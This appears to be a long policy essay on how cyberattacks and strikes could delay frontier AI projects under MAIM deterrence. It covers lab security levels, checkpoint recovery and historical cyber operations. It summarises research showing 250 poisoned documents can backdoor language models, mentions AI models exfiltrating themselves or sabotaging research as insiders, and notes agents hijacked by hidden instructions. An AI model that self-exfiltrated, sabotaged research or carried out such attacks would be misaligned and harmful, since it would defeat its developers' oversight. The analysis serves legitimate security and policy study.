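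Delaney lists forgoing security level 5 among the policies that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might support. Rivals could then see more of the project, and cyberattacks on it would work better, which would make missile strikes less likely. Someone who prefers the race would instead harden data centres in advance and spread training across several sites. Delaney does not adopt either position.

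There is some reason to leave a project open to cyberattack, because a rival that can't reach it through its network might bomb it instead. But the same openings let thieves steal the model's weights. The developer can't get stolen weights back, and the thief can run the model without the original safeguards. RAND notes that the thief then needs little more than computing power.

Delaney observes that a country that can keep stealing a rival's weights may never fall far behind, and so may not need to sabotage the rival's project, although a shortage of chips might stop it from making full use of what it stole. Weak security might then keep the peace for a while, but more than one state would have a dangerous model.

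A project that left a gap for states could also struggle to keep everyone else out. It could aim for RAND's level 4, which should stop criminals and most state operations but not the highest-priority ones. But the levels depend on what attackers can do, and AI is improving their abilities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) finds that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale with fewer resources. In a few years, a criminal group might manage an operation that only a leading state could have carried out in 2024, and it could then get in through the gap left for states.

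Weak security would also make it harder to keep control of the AI itself, and loss of control is one of the dangers MAIM is supposed to reduce. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the network or sabotage research as a kind of insider, and say the defences against it largely overlap with those against states.

MAIM's supporters could answer that a company should guard its weights closely while leaving its operations easy to interrupt. A company could partly do this, because limits on outgoing data stop theft without doing much against sabotage. But running only approved code, isolating networks and vetting staff protect against both. Few companies would also be willing to leave their cooling controls exposed so that a foreign government could disrupt them.

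Hardening is also a poor sign of hostile intent, because a company that isolates its network for fear of thieves looks much the same from outside as one preparing a secret bid for dominance. If states want to keep some leverage over each other's projects, inspections, which Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend, would be a better means than poor security. Level 5 security would remove much of the cyber threat, but large data centres would remain vulnerable to missiles.

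### What the best models add to the defence

Besides finding flaws in its own code, a company can use its models to watch for intruders. According to Blockchain News, the goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* include keeping records of all critical development work and having AI search them for signs of insider threats. Such a system might catch a saboteur with a valid password who deletes checkpoints or changes training code for no obvious reason. The roadmap records that Anthropic began two ambitious research projects in April 2026, though the company has withheld some details of its security to avoid helping attackers.

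Owning the best models helps less if attackers can use models that are nearly as good. The Hacktron researchers used one leading AI company's product to break into another. A developer can keep its newest model to itself for a time, but in its August report Anthropic expects models to improve faster than companies' defences mature. AI agents also create new risks inside the company, because they need passwords and permissions to do their work. An attacker who tricks an agent with hidden instructions may be able to use its access.

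The defender's advantage could still become very large after the threshold. Suppose a company had the 10,000 AI researchers imagined in *Superintelligence Strategy*, each working at 100 times human pace, and assigned 1% of them to security. If they were as good at security as at AI research, they would do the work of 10,000 human experts, ten times the number in the operation that level 5 is supposed to withstand. The attacker would have its own AI, but if it were behind in the race, it would probably have weaker models and fewer chips to run them on.

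## How long a successful attack would delay an AI project

A successful attack that only interrupts training would probably delay the project by minutes or hours, because large training runs already break down several times a day and operators have become very good at restarting them. An attack could cause a longer delay if it destroyed the saved copies of the model, corrupted the model without anyone noticing, or damaged equipment that is hard to replace.

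| Effect of the attack | What the project loses | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted run | Work since the last checkpoint, and time while the chips are idle | Engineers reload the checkpoint and restart |
| Corrupted model or dataset | Possibly all training since the corruption began | They find the cause, remove it and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Destroyed hardware | Computing capacity | The company moves the work to other chips and buys new ones |
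| Lost trust in the results | The use of models and findings that may be sound | Engineers check or repeat the doubtful work |

### Interrupted runs and checkpoints

In a training run, thousands of chips adjust the same model together, one step at a time. In the usual design, if one chip fails, all the others have to stop. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, but saving takes time too. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates the best compromise. If saving a checkpoint takes time *c*, the interval between checkpoints is *t*, and *g* chips each fail at a rate *λ*, the share of time lost is

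L = c/t + gλt/2

Here c/t is the time spent saving. The rest is work that the chips have to repeat after failures, which on average come halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when

t = √(2c / gλ)

Epoch AI applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) over 54 days. Meta had 419 failures, or about one every three hours. If each save takes 2.5 seconds, the best interval between saves is about four minutes, and Meta would lose about 2.1% of its training time. The formula leaves out the time to restart after a failure, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at five minutes. Adding it brings the loss to nearly 5%.

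An attacker that only crashed such a run would delay it by about seven minutes, two to repeat lost work and five to restart. Delaying the model by two weeks this way would take nearly 2,900 crashes. The delay becomes serious only if the attacker also destroys recent checkpoints. The table assumes that the chips are ready to restart within five minutes.

| Newest checkpoint that survives | Average delay | Share of a 54-day run |
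|---|---|---|
| From a run that saves every 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.009% |
| From a run that saves every 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.03% |
| One day old | 1 day | 2% |
| One week old | 1 week | 13% |
| None | Up to 54 days | Up to 100% |

The age of the newest surviving copy depends on where the company keeps its copies. Operators can store them in the memory of other chips in the cluster, which is faster than using a separate storage system. Epoch AI calculates that with three such copies, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would lose all of them at once in one of every 2.3 billion training runs. That calculation assumes that chips fail independently, but a power cut, or an intruder who controls the whole cluster, could erase every copy in memory within minutes. Epoch AI acknowledges that fires and power cuts call for copies in remote storage, so the age of the newest remote copy matters most in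 an attack.

### How operators restart

The most detailed recent figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and they show that stopping and restarting is a normal part of training a model there. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a system that in three months handled more than 38,000 failures with clear error messages and nearly 6,000 without them, such as runs that hung. Engineers stopped runs another 9,582 times to change the code or the data.

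Most of the remedies are simple. In 19 very large runs, removing a suspect machine resolved about a third of the failures, trying again resolved nearly a quarter, and going back to an older version of the training code resolved another 9%. ByteDance built this last remedy for its engineers' mistakes, but it would also undo sabotage that an intruder had put in a recent code change.

Google restarts even faster. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run across several data centres in which hardware failed several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest at about 97% of full speed, losing only tens of seconds each time. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

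| Run | Size | Interruptions | Share of time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 419 | About 95% to 98%, estimated |
| Dense model (ByteDance) | 9,600 GPUs for three months | 175 | Up to 97% |
| Mixture-of-experts model (ByteDance) | 9,600 GPUs for one month | 125 | Somewhat lower |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Several clusters of 8,960 chips | Several an hour | About 93% |

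The companies measure useful time in slightly different ways, so small differences in the last column mean little. Larger runs seem to lose more time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the 93% useful time for Gemini 2.5 with 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale.

Developers are working on training systems in which one part can fail without stopping the others. In Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and exchange updates without waiting for one another. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such groups spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group that could drop failed chips. If the groups were in different buildings, an attacker would have to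 hit several of them to stop the run. But the strictest security plans keep the most sensitive machines in one building, which might rule out spreading the groups this way.

All these systems are designed for accidents, which usually affect one machine at a time. ByteDance keeps four spare machines for a job on 1,024, because several machines rarely fail at once. An attacker could disable thousands at once, and do so again after the restart if it still had access. Even accidents sometimes overwhelm the automatic repairs. In the Gemini 2.5 run, these rare cases caused about half of the lost time, as much as all the routine reconfigurations.

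After an attack, the engineers would also have to find out how the intruder got in and rebuild the affected machines before they could safely resume. That could take days or weeks, even if reloading the checkpoint took five minutes. The published restart times are therefore minimum estimates of the delay from an attack on a whole cluster.

### The last good checkpoint

David Abecassis argues in MIRI's critique of MAIM that sabotaging a training run can at most make the developers lose progress. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end. Even if they noticed late, they could go back to the last version saved before the sabotage.

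This is convincing for a crash or any other obvious damage. For corruption that goes unnoticed, the delay has three parts:

delay = training since the last good checkpoint + time to find the cause + time to restart

Suppose an attacker starts corrupting a 54-day training run on day 20 and the developers notice on day 50. If the developers still have a checkpoint from day 20 and can tell that it is sound, they lose 30 days of training plus the time they need to investigate. If they can't work out when the corruption began, they may restart from an earlier checkpoint than necessary.

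Accidental hardware faults provide some evidence about how long corruption can stay hidden. A slightly defective chip sometimes makes a wrong calculation without reporting an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Wan and colleagues explain that the chips combine their results at every step, so a single faulty machine can contaminate the whole model. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance, and the company once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for one case. When a run began producing meaningless values, ByteDance took 71 minutes on average to fix it, compared with about a minute and a half for a common type of GPU error.

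Google now finds faulty machines much faster. On earlier runs the search could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps. In the Gemini 2.5 run, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the chips' results, which usually identified the faulty chip within minutes. It repeated 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real error, which is about one in 6,700 of all steps. Google's newest training chips also repeat a random sample of their own calculations. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this has exposed defective chips that every other test had missed, so earlier runs may well have contained errors that nobody found.

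Deliberate corruption could be harder to find. Google's comparison works because a faulty chip's result differs from a healthy chip's, or from its own when it repeats the step. If an attacker altered software that every chip runs, all the chips could produce the same wrong answer, as computers infected with fast16 would have done. The developers would then have to notice the problem in the model's behaviour.

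If an attacker introduces a large error into a training run, it will soon show up in the measurements that developers watch. A small error may do little harm, because training tolerates some noise. An error between these extremes might make a model much worse and still look like bad luck or a poor design choice. Public research doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do this way. The attacker would probably have to understand the training run about as well as the developers do.

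### Poisoned data

Abecassis's argument is weaker for corrupted training data, because there may be no recent checkpoint from before the corruption. The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to each training set. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In this case the behaviour was producing gibberish.

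With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

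If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the model reads the first one on average after only 0.4% of the run. A company that wanted a checkpoint with no poison would have to start again almost from the beginning. But it might be able to use a much later one. After two-fifths of the run, the model would have read about 100 of the documents, which were too few to create a working backdoor in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. So the developers might be able to repair the model without going back to an earlier checkpoint.

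The experiment does not show how well poisoning would work against a leading project. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's best, and did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. More importantly for MAIM, a backdoor of this kind hardly slows a project down by itself. Models that the researchers poisoned at a later stage of training did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. The developers would carry on as before until somebody used the trigger, or until they learned of the poisoning and stopped trusting the model.

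### Lost trust

Loss of trust can delay a project even if its models are sound. Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Delaney suggests that a state could merely claim to have planted one, which would exploit this uncertainty. The developers would have to decide how much checking is enough.

For some kinds of sabotage, checking is fairly cheap. Suppose that an attacker corrupted a share *q* of the steps in a run, and that the engineers repeat *n* randomly chosen steps on machines they trust. Their chance of catching at least one corrupted step is

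P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the attacker corrupted 1% of the training steps, engineers who repeat 300 steps chosen at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted step. If the attacker corrupted one step in 10,000, they would have to repeat about 30,000 to have the same chance. They can start from many checkpoints at once, so spare chips shorten the wait. But repeating steps can't reveal poisoned documents, because the same documents produce the same result again. Developers have to look for poisoned documents by searching the data or probing the model's behaviour, and neither method can prove that there are none.

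Doubts would delay a project the most after it had handed its research to AI systems. If the developers suspected the model that writes their code and judges their experiments, they might have to recheck months of its work or go back to the previous model. If that model was three months older, the project could lose up to three months of progress, except for any newer results the developers could confirm. Raising such doubts is probably the most promising way for a cyberattack to cause a long delay without damaging any equipment. However, the attacker can't easily predict the delay, because it depends on how cautious the developers are. A company afraid of losing the race might accept the risk and carry on.

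### What missiles could achieve

A model published in 2026 estimates how far military strikes on computing capacity would delay superintelligence in the United States or China, which provides a useful comparison for cyberattacks. The model starts with a forecast of each country's AI chips and a target for how much computing superintelligence requires. Better algorithms count towards the target because they get more out of each chip. The model then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. In the model, algorithms keep improving after the chips are lost, but more slowly.

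A one-time strike that destroys between 50% and 90% of today's chips causes little delay, because each year's new chips are faster and more numerous than the previous year's. Destroying the chip factories causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. But attacking factories works best early, and by the time AI systems are clearly dangerous, the rival will have already installed most of the chips it needs. No attack in the last year of development gained more than three years, even in the harshest scenario, where the attacker destroys 90% of the chips and then 90% of the new ones every month.

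The country under attack can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government can give 90% of them to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses them all for research. Suppose the company owned a fifth of the country's chips before the strike. The model assumes that customers take up 37% of a leading company's capacity, so the company would have been using about 12.6% of the country's chips for research. If a strike destroyed 70% of all chips, pooling would give the company 27% of the original total, more than twice what it had used for research before. It would have fewer chips for research than before only if the strike destroyed over 86% of the country's chips. In the model itself, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a strike on both chips and factories.

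These results rest on uncertain forecasts, and some assumptions favour the defender. The model assumes that the country keeps building data centres at the planned pace, but private investors and insurers might pull out after the first missile, and governments would then have to pay. Pooling chips would also be harder if they belonged to different companies and were of different types. On the other hand, the attacker in the model would have to strike several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. The nearest real case is much smaller. In March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, Help Net Security reports. The attacks caused regional outages.

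### Why a cyberattack would usually achieve less

A cyberattack usually leaves the chips intact. If an attacker stops the cooling, for example, overheating GPUs slow down, and ByteDance's monitoring detects the rise in temperature within ten seconds, so the operators can switch the machines off. Abecassis expects even malware that damages hardware directly to cause only a slowdown. AI companies use different kinds of equipment in many places, he argues, so the operators would probably discover the attack and cut the power before it had spread to most of the equipment.

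A cyberattack on one company also leaves chip factories and other companies' data centres working. Partial damage to a data centre does not necessarily stop all work there. Jouppi and colleagues write that in Google's 2018 clusters, all 1,024 chips had to be in place before anyone could use them. Since 2021, each rack of 64 chips can start work as soon as engineers have installed and tested it, and optical switches route connections around broken parts.

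An AI project that has crossed MAIM's threshold may also be easier to restart than a training run. Its thousands of automated researchers would be copies of a finished model, so a company that still had the weights and its research records could run them on any suitable chips. If an attack shut down one data centre, the company could move the copies to another, though it might have to interrupt service to customers to free up chips.

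In some circumstances, a cyberattack could still delay a project about as long as a missile strike would. If it erased every copy of the weights and the training code, the project would lose months of work even though no chip was damaged. If it wrecked large transformers or other made-to-order electrical equipment, the site might be without power for months. If it corrupted the firmware on many chips, the owner might have to replace them, even if they still worked, because they could no longer be trusted.

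Secrecy can also prolong the delay. A missile strike gives a government an obvious reason to take over the surviving chips and spend heavily on the leading project. If the developers mistook the sabotage for a series of ordinary bugs, nobody would have that reason, and the delay might outlast one caused by a more destructive attack. But a state that wanted its rival to know why the project was failing would lose this advantage.

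In most cases, a successful cyberattack would probably delay a project by days to a few weeks. The developers would spend most of that time removing the intruder and checking the systems. This estimate is a judgement, because there is no public record of a state attacking a large training cluster. An attack that ruined all the backups, or made the developers distrust months of work, could delay the project by several months.

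### What a few weeks are worth

In the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI researchers make a decade's progress in a year. A project that stops for three weeks at that pace finishes only three weeks late. It forgoes as much progress as researchers would make in about seven months at the old speed, but it needs only three weeks to make that progress once it restarts.

The value of those three weeks to the attacker depends on how far behind it is. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, puts the leading company's competitors three to nine months behind. A three-week delay would remove nearly a quarter of a three-month lead but only about 8% of a nine-month one. A leader that started three months ahead would still have ten weeks, in which it could do almost two years of ordinary research if it were working at ten times the normal speed. Astral Codex Ten's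 *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that a country facing even a three-month American lead might consider something as dramatic as missile strikes on data centres. Cutting that lead to ten weeks would do little to reassure such a country.

A short delay matters more if the whole process is short. If recursion takes a year to lead to superintelligence, a three-week delay gives other governments only 6% more time to respond. If it takes three weeks, the same delay doubles their time. They could use the extra time to negotiate or to prepare a more destructive attack. In the three-week case, however, the first attack would have to succeed within days of the crossing.

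An attacker could also strike repeatedly. If it stopped the project for three weeks in every three months, a year's research would take almost 16 months. Abecassis has seen a similar slowdown in tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both kept making progress more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, but he hasn't yet seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles stopped AI development. In a real conflict, the attacker would also need a working exploit and new access for each strike, against a company it had attacked three months before.

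## The odds that a prepared attack works on the day it is ordered

To delay a project, an attack must work when it is ordered, which requires several things to go right at once. If we assign each a fairly generous, made-up probability, a single prepared attack succeeds about two times in five. Preparing backups improves the odds, but one change at the target can disable them all. Several recent cyberattacks seem to have worked when their planners wanted, though mostly under conditions that are unlikely to hold for an AI project near a threshold.

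### Multiplying the parts

On the day of the attack, the exploit must still work, the access must have survived, and the payload must have its intended effect. The chance of success is

P = P(exploit works) × P(access survives, if the exploit works) × P(payload works, if both do)

Suppose these chances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The figures are invented, because only the attacking agencies could supply real ones. Their product is 0.392, so the attack would fail about three times in five, even though each part would probably work. A 90% chance of success would require three equally reliable parts to each work about 97% of the time.

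The second and third chances assume that the earlier parts work, because the same events at the target affect all of them. Suppose access survives 70% of the time when the exploit still works but only 20% when it doesn't, since a company that replaces vulnerable software often rebuilds the machines around it. Access then survives 60% of the time overall. A planner who multiplied by 0.6 instead of 0.7 would get 0.34, which is too low because it counts some of the same failures twice.

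The invented figures apply to a capability that somebody regularly checks and repairs. One left alone for a year would be much less likely to work. If a new chain of four exploits has about a 40% chance of lasting the year, as RAND's data suggest, and deep access has at most a 30% chance, the attack would work about 8% of the time.

### What spares add

An attacker can prepare several capabilities against the same project and succeed if any one of them works. If three have the same odds and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

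P = 1 − (1 − 0.392)³ ≈ 0.78

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long distrusted calculations like this. A plant has several emergency generators, but they are little help if whatever stops one also stops the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause. It attributes many of these failures to conditions around the components, such as poor maintenance, rather than to the components themselves. Sabotage capabilities aimed at one AI project are all subject to the same conditions, which the rival controls.

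Suppose a common cause with probability *c* would disable every capability, and that each one otherwise works with probability *q*, independently of the rest. With *n* capabilities, the chance of success is

P = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

To make the cases comparable, the table keeps the odds for a single capability at 0.392 and changes only how much of the risk is shared. When *c* is 0.3, for example, *q* is 0.56.

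| Capabilities | No common cause | Common cause with probability 0.3 | Common cause with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If there is a 0.3 chance that a common cause disables every capability at once, three capabilities give about a 0.64 chance that at least one works, and no number of capabilities raises that chance above 0.7. The third capability adds eight percentage points, and the next two together add only five. After that, a state would do better to reduce the shared risk than to build more capabilities.

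Several prepared attacks could plausibly fail together for any of three reasons. The company could patch many vulnerabilities at once after a better bug-finding model is released. It could redesign its cluster. If it moves its training to a new site with different chips and a different scheduler, payloads written for the old cluster will have nothing to act on. Finally, it could discover one operation, which would set off a search for the others.

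The attacker could aim its capabilities at different targets, such as the training software, the cooling and the company that supplies the electricity. If the AI company then patched all its servers, two of the three capabilities would still work. Moving to a new site might still defeat them all, and each additional kind of target needs its own specialists and long preparation.

A failure also lowers the odds that the remaining capabilities will work. If the common cause has a probability of 0.3 and the first of the three capabilities fails on the day, there is about an even chance that the common cause is responsible. The chance that the next one works falls from 0.39 to 0.28. The NRC applies the same reasoning to nuclear plants, where the failure of one component raises the estimated risk that identical components will fail. Its analysts don't lower that estimate merely because one of those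 components later passes a test.

### Libya in 2011

These odds are hard to compare with experience, but in a few known cases a government wanted a cyber effect at a particular time. In March 2011, before the United States and its allies bombed Libya's air defences, American officials considered disabling them by cyberattack. According to *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya* (Schmitt and Shanker, 2011), the attack would have stopped early-warning radars from passing information to missile batteries. Officials thought it had a good chance of working, but they dropped it largely because it might not have been ready before Muammar Gaddafi's forces could overrun the rebel city of Benghazi.

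The air campaign in Libya began on 19 March. Officials had estimated that a cyber weapon for use there would take about a year to build, including the time needed to find vulnerabilities, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. accelerating cyberweapon research* (2012).

Besides time, officials worried about setting a precedent for Russia and China, and about revealing American techniques over what seemed a minor threat. They also couldn't settle whether the president could order the attack without informing Congress. Aircraft, cruise missiles and drones were a good alternative, since they could destroy the radars. A few weeks later, planners proposed a much smaller cyberattack to stop Pakistani radar from spotting the helicopters in the raid on Osama bin Laden. Officials refused again, and the military used helicopters that were hard to detect.

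Only anonymous sources confirmed the Libyan plan. Two were defence officials who spoke to the news agency AFP, and one of them said the government was never "close to pulling the trigger" (AFP, *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war*, 2011).

In this case, as with MAIM's threat, somebody else's actions set the deadline. By the time Benghazi was in danger, it was too late to begin work that would take a year.

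### Nitro Zeus

The United States started much earlier with Nitro Zeus, its plan to attack Iranian infrastructure. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, trace its roots to the Bush administration and say it grew in 2009 and 2010. The plan targeted Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid.

Most public knowledge of the upkeep comes from sources for the documentary *Zero Days*. According to BuzzFeed News' *U.S. Hacked Into Iran's Critical Civilian Infrastructure For Massive Cyberattack*, American hackers returned to the Iranian networks almost every night to check that their access still worked and that their code wouldn't interfere with other programs. They reportedly had hundreds of thousands of implants in place. If each visit had carried even a 1% risk of discovery, few footholds would have lasted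 a year. So either the risk was far smaller, or the hackers kept losing footholds and replacing them.

Accounts of the cost differ. Mazetti and Sanger reported thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, while the film's sources spoke of hundreds of people over several years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Tens of millions would not pay thousands of people for a year, so Mazetti and Sanger's figure probably leaves out salaries.

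Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. The government shelved it after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the White House, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment. Nightly visits could confirm that the exploits and access were still good, but not what the payloads would do. Mazzetti and Sanger report that planners had only a rough idea of how Iran's networks connected. One of the film's sources feared that an attack on part of the grid might black out the whole country.

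American intelligence agencies also prepared a worm to destroy the circuitry that powered the centrifuges at Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The agreement removed the reason to use the worm too. Together, the two plans are the best public evidence that a rich state can keep cyberattacks in preparation for years against a particular adversary, at least if that adversary's power stations and radars change slowly.

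### Viasat

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of customer modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The timing was close to ideal, since the attack began about an hour before the troops moved in, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022).

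The attack on Viasat may nearly have missed its date. On the afternoon or evening of 23 February, the attackers failed several times to log in to the system Viasat's administrators used to manage the network. They found a login that worked hours later, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. They may have had other ways in, but if they depended on this login, an ordinary password change that week could have stopped them.

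Opinions differ on how much preparation the attack took. A Viasat executive said some of it showed a deep understanding of the network, while other parts used tools already there. CyberScoop reported that the security scholar Thomas Rid thought it needed less preparation than people had assumed. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) attributes the break-in to a misconfigured remote-login device. A year later the company still couldn't explain how the attackers had got into that device, though it had ruled out a zero-day (The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023)).

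Once inside, the attackers sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. Between 40,000 and 45,000 modems went offline. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with requests to stop disconnected modems from reconnecting. Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine and cut remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

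The Viasat hack was a clear technical success, but its military benefit is doubtful. The Ukrainian official Victor Zhora first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications". He later told Kim Zetter that satellite links were only a backup for the armed forces, which mainly used land lines and could still coordinate (Zetter, *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*). Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project that tracks cyber incidents, judges that the attack had a limited effect on military and police communications.

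The attack on Viasat is the best confirmed of these cases. The company published its own account, and in May 2022 the United States and European governments attributed the attack to Russia. Viasat responded by moving the service to new infrastructure, much of which it built from scratch.

### Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026

In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in less than half an hour. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites anonymous officials who said that Cyber Command had disrupted a military system connected to the sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft. The hackers attacked a single weak point on the network, such as a router or server, instead of breaking into the fortified sites. The officials wouldn't say what kind of device it was.

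Officially, Cyber Command says only that it was proud to support the operation, and the top US general, Dan Caine, praised its contribution. Outsiders don't know how long the preparation took and can't tell how many missiles Iran would have fired without the cyberattack.

The evidence is weaker still for the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and Caine said that Cyber Command and others had combined "different effects" to clear a path for the raid. Former officials and security experts told Axios that the blackouts showed several signs of a military cyber operation (Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026)).

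But gunfire had also damaged the substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos of bullet holes, fires and oil leaks at three of them. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors harm to civilians, confirmed where the damage was. Experts told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyber cause.

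A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that power returned within minutes in a few areas and after a couple of hours in others. Some experts associate the short outages with a cyberattack and the longer ones with physical damage. The length of an outage is weak evidence of its cause, because the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid caused outages of several hours.

Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that finding the cyber targets had probably taken months and preparing the physical strikes only days. He called the grid an easy target for hackers because it was old, underfunded and poorly defended. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), a commentary from a London defence think tank, adds that the grid had been failing for years, so sabotage is hard to tell from decay. Even if hackers caused the blackout, RUSI argues, the raid depended on disabling the air defences, which the United States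 could have done by jamming or bombing.

### What the successful attacks had in common

| Case | Preparation | Who set the date | Result | Officially confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | Not begun in time; a year needed | Gaddafi, by advancing on Benghazi | Dropped in favour of air strikes | Nothing on the record |
| Nitro Zeus | Several years, with frequent checks | Depended on a future conflict | Never used | Nothing |
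| Viasat, 2022 | Length unknown; login found hours before | Russia | Over 40,000 modems offline; military effect probably small | The attack, and Russian responsibility according to Western governments |
| Iran, 2025 | Unknown | United States | Reportedly helped to stop missile launches | Cyber Command's support, without details |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Probably months | United States | Local outages of disputed cause | A contribution by Cyber Command, but not a cyber blackout |

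In the three attacks that went ahead, the attacker chose the date. If an attacker can wait until its checks show a working exploit and working access, the only remaining risk is that the payload fails. With the invented figures, waiting raises its chance of success from 0.39 to 0.7. A state that has promised to act when a rival crosses a threshold can't wait, so it has to use whatever exploit and access it has that week.

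The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a partial exception. Uren (2026) recounts in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that the attackers timed their first strike to a meeting of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with senior officials. Hacked traffic cameras and phone networks helped confirm the meeting, and a cyber operation reportedly blocked phone calls that could have warned the bodyguards. So a well-prepared state can act at a time set by its target's schedule. But Israel had spent years building this access, and if the access had failed that morning, the attackers could presumably have waited for another meeting.

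The attackers also needed little time. American aircraft were over the Iranian nuclear sites for less than half an hour in 2025, and the commandos in Caracas needed one night. Uren thinks the advantage from cyber operations in the 2026 war lasted only a few hours. The Iranian government shut down the country's internet about four hours after the attacks began, though CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* describes this mostly as an extension of restrictions imposed during protests in January. A four-hour outage would barely set back an AI project that can restart from a checkpoint.

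Other forces were also ready to exploit the disruption. Bombers flew through the gap in Iran's air defences, and helicopters reached Maduro's compound. If the cyberattacks had failed, commanders could have relied more on jamming and bombs. A cyberattack on an AI project would have to cause the whole delay by itself, unless the state was also willing to bomb the data centre, in which case the bombs would probably do most of the damage.

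Whether an attack works also depends on the target. Erica Lonergan, a former director at the US government's Cyberspace Solarium Commission, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were ideal cases for using cyber operations to support conventional forces. She warned against drawing conclusions from them about an adversary like China, the most likely target of an American threat against an AI project.

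An AI threshold might still give the attacker some of these advantages. If the rival took a year to get from the threshold to superintelligence, the attacker could choose a good day within that year and fix whatever had failed. As in Iran, it could also look for a weaker system that the well-guarded training cluster depends on, such as a supplier's network or the controls of a power station. That would improve the odds of getting in, though a company with a second supplier or its own generators might lose little.

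### Failures that stay secret

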